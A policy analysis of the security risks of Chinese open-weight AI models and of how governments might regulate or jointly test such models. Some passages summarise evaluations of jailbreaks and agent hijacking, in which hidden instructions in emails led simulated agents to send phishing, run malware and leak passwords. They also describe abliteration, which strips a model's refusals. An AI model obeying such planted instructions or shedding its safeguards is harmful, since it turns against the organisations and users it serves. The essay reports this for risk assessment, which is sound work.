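Jailbreaks and agent hijacking are the two weaknesses that matter to an organisation that adopts a model. In a jailbreak, one of the organisation's own users gets the model to help with something harmful. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads during a task, and uses them to take control of the model. Hijacking is usually more dangerous to the organisation because the attacker doesn't need an account there.

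DeepSeek's models did badly in 2025 tests of their resistance to jailbreaking and agent hijacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the company's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The release also quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a political message, but the gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason.

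By July 2026 the evidence was more mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American models. Just Security's prediction that no Chinese model would come close to passing a standard on such matters therefore looks too strong, at least for hijacking. A buyer should check results for the exact version it plans to use.

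### Dependence

The House committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models are worse in one way, because companies can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence.

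Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, so the risk of relying on a foreign developer is that it may stop releasing new versions. Anysphere, for example, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and would need a new base model to stay competitive if Moonshot stopped publishing.

Buyers outside the United States also have to weigh the risk of losing access to upgrades against the risk of depending on an American service. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The American order against Anthropic had just shown that it could. Suddenly losing a service is worse in the short run than losing access to upgrades.

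### The accusation that Moonshot copied Claude

Soon after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber agency CISA repeated the charge and linked five other Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) to distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The House committees say federal investigations found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from.

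The agreement of several agencies is some evidence for the claim, but they have not published enough for outsiders to check it, as Mozilla complained. The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Foreign users had access to it for a few days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. That was long enough to collect examples for the last stages of training, but Fable 5 can hardly be the source of most of K3's ability. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer, and Anthropic had already accused it of using them.

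The accusation creates a legal risk, but even if it is true, it doesn't make K3 more dangerous to run. If the US Treasury put sanctions on Moonshot, an American cloud company with a K3 licence agreement would probably have to end it. A hospital running its own copy would be less exposed because it pays Moonshot nothing.

### The American dispute of July and August 2026

American officials had considered restrictions long before K3. The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The same year, a government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports that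 the administration then held off on listing the company to avoid angering Beijing.

K3 revived the idea. On the day of Kratsios's accusation, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. Over the following weeks, officials discussed several options:

- sanctions on the Chinese developers
- putting them on the Entity List
- banning American cloud companies from doing business with them
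- making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability
- limiting which models federal agencies may use

The Entity List would have done the least to keep the models out, because it restricts what Americans may send to a listed company but not what they may download from it. Z.ai is already on the list, but Just Security notes that two major coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated its models.

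Opposition came quickly. On 22 July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration, saying that blocking foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence", Hürriyet Daily News reports. Two days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in a post on X, and NVIDIA and other large companies published their joint statement in favour of open weights around the same time. Executives at NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Meta also lobbied in private, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. They feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to lock in their lead. The Times reports that both had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, but Anthropic's chief executive maintains that the company never advocated a ban. Christopher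 Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

By August the administration had dropped the bans for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Xi Jinping's planned visit in September gave it another reason to wait. But the retreat was only partial. On 24 July, the same day as Huang's post, the secretary of homeland security had signed the order against DeepSeek, which the government did not publish until October. This fits what a source told Axios at the time, that the real policy would be "slower and more durable" than a ban and would work through procurement rules and pressure on companies.

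### What is restricted in December 2026

The DHS order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have. It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a plain reading, that includes models such as Rakuten AI 3.0, which a Japanese company built on DeepSeek V3. Many federal contractors must make a reasonable search for such products and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions. The defence department and the director of national intelligence have issued their own orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower.

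The order makes no distinction between DeepSeek's website and a copy of its weights on a government server, although most of the reasons for the order apply only to the website. It also names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't stop a civilian agency from using Kimi or Qwen.

Other governments' restrictions also apply mostly to official use. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) lists bans for officials in Belgium, Italy and Taiwan, and restrictions in Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands.

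American businesses can still use Chinese open-weight models in their ordinary work. The House committees want to ban the models from all federal systems and contract work, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but Congress has not acted. A separate rule from November restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which may slow their next models but doesn't affect anyone using the current ones. It also repeals the Diffusion Rule, which the government had already stopped enforcing, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

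### The European route

The EU's AI Act has the same rules for every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whatever country it comes from. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required such developers to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

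Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They also don't need a legal representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary, so a European buyer can start by asking for the summary.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines define "open-source" fairly strictly and exclude licences that require some users to negotiate separate commercial terms. K3's licence requires this of large hosting companies, so K3 probably doesn't qualify as open-source.

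The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. This difference is justified because publishing a model lets outsiders study it, which makes some of the paperwork less necessary, but doesn't make a dangerous ability any safer.

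This threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export rules, so it covers more models. By the usual rule of thumb, K3 would exceed the threshold if Moonshot trained the model on more than about 16 trillion tokens, which is likely for a model of its size. The larger Apertus model is below the threshold.

The Commission has had the power to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and they left the open-source exemption in place. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but for an open-weight model this would only remove it from the official download page, and copies that others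 already have would remain.

### American bills that would require approval

Congress is considering stronger powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would let a Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three has become law.

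Approval matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a regulator can suspend a closed model later. But approval rules work only on developers the regulator has authority over. If Moonshot uploaded an unapproved model from Beijing, American officials could act only against the companies that host or use it. A strict approval rule could therefore hold back American open-weight developers more than Chinese ones, unless it also covered hosting.

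### What each measure can achieve once the file is public

| Measure | What it can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use or hosting | Keep the model out of law-abiding businesses and off large cloud services | Recall copies or stop criminals |
| Procurement rules | Protect government systems and those of contractors | Find derivatives that hide their origin |
| Testing | Show within days which worries are justified | Rule out a well-hidden backdoor |
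| Domestic alternatives | Give buyers a reason to switch | Help quickly, or make existing models safer |

A ban does the least to stop the people who cause the most concern. The House committees cite reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. A law barring American companies from using DeepSeek would not have stopped the attack.

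A hosting ban would have more effect on a model as large as K3, which few organisations can run themselves, than on a small Qwen model, which runs on a laptop. The Commerce Department might be able to impose one under an existing power. It used this power in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software because of the company's exposure to Russian law, and in 2025 against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. But Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, has warned that scaring off the big cloud companies would just push start-ups to "sketchier providers".

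Procurement rules are easier to defend, because any organisation may choose what runs on its own systems. They can also spread. Just Security gives the example of SP 800-171, an American security guideline that began as advice and became a condition of defence contracts. The main difficulty is knowing which models a product contains, so the House committees propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list them for each product. It would help with honest suppliers, who may not know what their own suppliers used.

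Testing is the cheapest measure, and the others depend on it. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on K3 a week after its launch. Fast testing is of no use if the results aren't published. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the results then went unpublished for months. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. Buyers shouldn't assume that their cloud provider has tested a model. Microsoft once announced that it had tested DeepSeek-R1, but its documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

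A ministry can use such results to decide, job by job, whether to use a model. It could reasonably let K3 summarise public documents on an isolated machine after a few days of checks. It should ask for much more evidence before letting K3 read and act on incoming email, and it might never let K3 write code for a weapons system.

Building an American alternative takes the longest but addresses the reason people choose Chinese models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The House committees propose a national programme that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing, lawful access to the best closed models for training, and the government as a customer. Price is probably a harder problem than performance. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, where a model a few months behind the best is often good enough.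 An American model could compete there without catching up on every test if it were cheap enough. It would still be foreign to a buyer in Kenya or Brazil, though, and would need the same checks.

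## Setting rules between governments

A government can restrain its own developers, but it cannot stop foreign developers from publishing an equally capable model. If one does, criminals everywhere get the model anyway, and the country that held back has given up users and influence for nothing. Rules on dangerous open-weight models therefore need agreement among all the countries whose developers could publish them. No such agreement exists, and so far governments have mostly agreed to talk, compare tests and warn each other about accidents.

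### Why each country may prefer to publish

Suppose developers in two countries, A and B, have each finished an equally dangerous model, and each government decides whether to let its developer publish the weights. The payoffs here are invented and rest on these assumptions:

- If either country publishes, misuse costs each country 4 points. A second equal model adds no harm, because criminals already have the first.
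- A country that publishes alone gains 5 points in users, income and influence.
- If both publish, they share the users and gain 2 points each.

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B 1 |
| **A publishes** | A 1, B −4 | A −2, B −2 |

A does better by publishing whether B holds back (1 instead of 0) or publishes (−2 instead of −4). B faces the same choice, so both publish and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

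Something similar could have happened in 2025. OpenAI tested altered copies of gpt-oss before publishing the model, and Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, criminals would have had to wait only a few weeks for a similar model.

Changing the numbers changes the outcome:

- If publishing a model above an agreed limit brings a penalty of more than 2 points, such as lost access to foreign markets, each country does better by holding back whatever the other does.
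- If misuse costs 6 points instead of 4, a country that publishes alone ends up at −1. Each country then prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but publishes if it doesn't.
- If defenders cut the cost of misuse to 1 point, both countries get 1 point when both publish, so they no longer need to hold back.
- If the countries face the same choice with every new model, cheating gains 1 point once. It then costs 2 points in each later round if the other country responds by publishing too.

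The example treats A and B as equals, but the United States and China are not. The leading American companies earn most of their money from closed models, so a limit on publishing would do them little harm. Chinese developers don't have enough chips to serve customers worldwide, and they reach many foreign users by publishing their models. If China scores −3 when both countries hold back and −2 when both publish, it has no reason to sign an agreement to hold back.

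Chinese officials have reacted much as this would predict. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said they naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. An agreement that also limited closed models would be easier for China to accept.

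An agreement between two countries may also include too few countries. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* places France alongside the United States and China at the forefront of open-weight development. If the United States and China agreed not to release dangerous models, and a French company published an equally capable one, both countries would still suffer the harm. More countries will probably be able to train such models as the methods spread, so an agreement is more likely to delay a dangerous release than to prevent it permanently.

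### What outsiders can check

Countries are reluctant to sign agreements if they cannot check compliance. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open weights are unusually promising for such checks. A government can download a foreign open-weight model, remove its refusals and measure what it can do, whereas testing a closed one depends on the developer granting access.

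Evaluators in both countries already test open models. CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has checked 15 leading open coding models in China for misuse and other risks. Some tests need access to a model's internals. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than usual.

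Loke and Casper add that the two governments have similar interests. Both see open models as a source of growth, and a serious incident could turn the public in either country against these models.

The weakness of this argument is that the checks happen after release. If Chinese evaluators download an American model on Monday and find on Friday that it exceeds an agreed limit, criminals have already had it for four days. Outsiders also cannot reliably work out from a model's weights what data it was trained on, or test a model that its developer keeps secret.

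Testing after publication can still show whether earlier tests were honest. If an institute tests the weights before release and records the file's hash, anyone can later confirm that the developer published the same file and repeat the tests. If the institute had covered up a bad result, other governments could find out within days and refuse to accept its next report. This makes it easier to rely on tests by a rival country's institute, but someone still has to test the model before release.

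### What governments could agree to do

| Proposal | Who must do what | How others could check | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared capability thresholds | Governments agree on a dangerous test result; developers do not publish models that reach it | Repeat the test on published weights | A country outside the agreement publishes |
| Common tests before release | Developers give an approved institute the weights and wait for the result | Compare the published file with the tested one | The tests are too weak, or a developer does not wait |
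| Mutual recognition | Each country accepts the other's test reports | Retest a sample of published models | An institute goes easy on its own country's companies |
| Early warning to defenders | Developers tell software maintainers about flaws their models find | Look for flaws with the published model and ask maintainers whether they knew | Repairs take too long, or spy agencies want to keep flaws secret |
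| Incident channel | Governments tell each other about serious incidents | Compare warnings with evidence from victims | Nobody sees what happens on private machines |
| Hardware control | Chip makers build in checks and governments require them | Inspect signed records from the chips | People use older, smuggled or ordinary chips |

A threshold has to specify the test in detail, including the number of runs. Suppose governments agreed that an open-weight model must not complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network in any of ten runs. Kimi K3 would not meet this threshold, because it completed the attack once. But a model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing to complete the attack in all ten runs, so a dangerous model could pass by luck. With 40 runs, that chance falls to about 1.5%. Each run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 40 runs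 would cost less than $2,000, so cost is a weak reason to use a small sample.

Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for open-weight models, but the United States and China each have some of what they would need for common tests before release. An American order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order does not directly mention testing. CAISI has separate agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In China, officials can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services.

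Mutual recognition would be harder. China's AI Safety Governance Framework calls for safety checks by developers during training and lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators. But it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to ongoing access, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. American officials would therefore have to accept results without seeing much of how Chinese evaluators reached them, and Chinese officials would have the same problem with American results.

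Loke and Casper suggest starting with a working group of technical experts, which could later develop shared standards and then limits for both open and closed models. Testing the same published model at institutes in both countries and working out why the results differ would be a good first task, since neither side would need to reveal a secret or delay a release.

Early warning is also a small burden on developers, because it delays a release only for as long as repairs take. In the two-country example, it works by reducing the harm from misuse. The June order directs the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that helps companies find and repair software flaws. Foreign developers could send their findings to a body like this, or directly to the software's maintainers if they distrust the American government.

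### Controlling the chips

Hardware controls are the only proposal in the table that could limit what people do with weights after downloading them. Gomes proposes giving AI chips a protected component that signs a record of the software they run, a process called attestation. Chips could limit the size of any job without a valid record, and inspectors could check the records for training that removes safeguards. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system.

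A few companies could introduce this feature, because NVIDIA dominates the design of AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. But the controls would miss chips already in use, which don't have the component, and small models, which run on laptops. Removing a model's refusals can take minutes, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also interfere with ordinary research. Gomes acknowledges the problems of older hardware and civil liberties.

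The controls would work better on models as large as K3, which need several powerful chips. But China would be unlikely to trust a control designed by an American company. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was ordering few of NVIDIA's H200 chips while it built its own, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. Chinese chip makers would have to add the same component and let foreigners inspect it. Hardware control is therefore a long-term project and can do little about models released in the next year or two.

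### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

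On 20 September 2026, Bessent met China's chief economic official, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the talks left out controls on chip exports. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

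In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the governments were still establishing the incident channel. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes these remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

None of these announcements mentions open weights. American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state groups was on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, but Loke and Casper note that neither government had confirmed this.

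The incident channel is also better suited to closed models. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. OpenAI could identify its own models as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July, but if a criminal had used a private copy of GLM-5.3, Z.ai would probably have had nothing to report. To cover open weights, the channel would also need reports from victims and cloud companies.

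Binding limits look unlikely for now. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said the two countries had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this.

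Bessent also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A government that believes this will probably care more about staying ahead than about shared limits. Exchanging test methods and warnings doesn't require either side to slow down, which may be why these proposals have progressed further than limits have.

### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. In its text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards and the importance of addressing that risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The text gives the example of abliteration, which finds and deletes the internal pattern behind a model's refusals.

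This wording doesn't commit anyone to worst-case tests or a delay before release. Some of the firmer promises hardly apply to open weights. For example, developers promise ways to shut down models "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

The promises about testing may be more useful. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. A small country could use these results to judge a model before adopting it. The signatories also promised to follow safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. This wording would allow one country to accept another's standards, although the text sets up no procedure for this.

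Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Macron later counted 18 heads of state and government. OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face signed, but the published lists include none of the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

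Macron wants companies to accept the declaration's principles as a condition of access to markets. If large markets enforced this condition, it would act like the penalty in the two-country example. Moonshot could lose its paying customers in Europe under a European ban, though the ban would not stop Europeans from downloading the weights.

### National testing institutes and the United Nations

The Paris Call also gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects national testing institutes. The network's founding members in 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The British and American institutes' joint report on Kimi K3 is the clearest example of national institutes working together on an open-weight model.

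In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched a separate initiative to pool tests and evaluation resources, according to Tanner and colleagues. It invites organisations from around the world to join. Two groups with different tests could make mutual recognition harder, because a model might pass one group's tests and fail the other's.

The UN's scientific panel of 40 experts discusses open weights in more detail than the Paris Call does. Its July report rates developers' ability to reduce misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models, and as the maximum available but still insufficient for closed ones. The panel thinks open weights help countries stay independent, but it also thinks it is important to close the safety gap between open and closed models as open ones become able to threaten national infrastructure.

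The panel's mandate is to inform governments without telling them what to do, so it does not propose rules. Its first full report is due in 2027.

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wants countries to make their assessments comparable and to share lessons from serious incidents and near misses.

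Reports of Guterres's call for a global AI framework by dpa-AFX, Xinhua (*Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026) and WAM (*UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026) do not mention open weights. A framework that omits them would have a serious gap, because most oversight of open-weight models has to happen before release. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep governments to the one-year schedule.

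### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most countries have no developer that could publish a frontier model, so they don't face the choice in the two-country example. They still get a free model when someone else publishes one, and they suffer from its misuse. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

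These countries can at least take part at the UN, where the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in the consultations beforehand to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments would therefore probably resist a rule that took open models away and offered nothing in return.

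Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips that AI needs. Most other countries would have to rely on foreign cloud services if they lost access to open models. A fair agreement that limits publishing models would also have to provide affordable access to hosted models or computing power. At Bridgetown, participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, and Guterres has suggested a global fund to build countries' AI capacity.

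These countries can also influence the rules by acting together. A group of them could refuse to buy models that lack a published test report, which would matter to companies that want to sell hosted services there. Sierra Leone and Bahrain have signed the Paris Call, so they can at least help develop its common tests.

Open weights also let these countries do their own testing. The UN panel notes that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local crimes, such as East African scams that use mobile money. American and Chinese institutes are unlikely to look for such problems first. A regional laboratory could afford to rent enough older chips to run Kimi K3 for five days, which would cost about $7,700 at Hyperstack's price, but finding skilled staff would be harder. If the laboratory published its methods and results,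 American and Chinese officials could repeat the tests, which would make the findings hard to dismiss in a negotiation.
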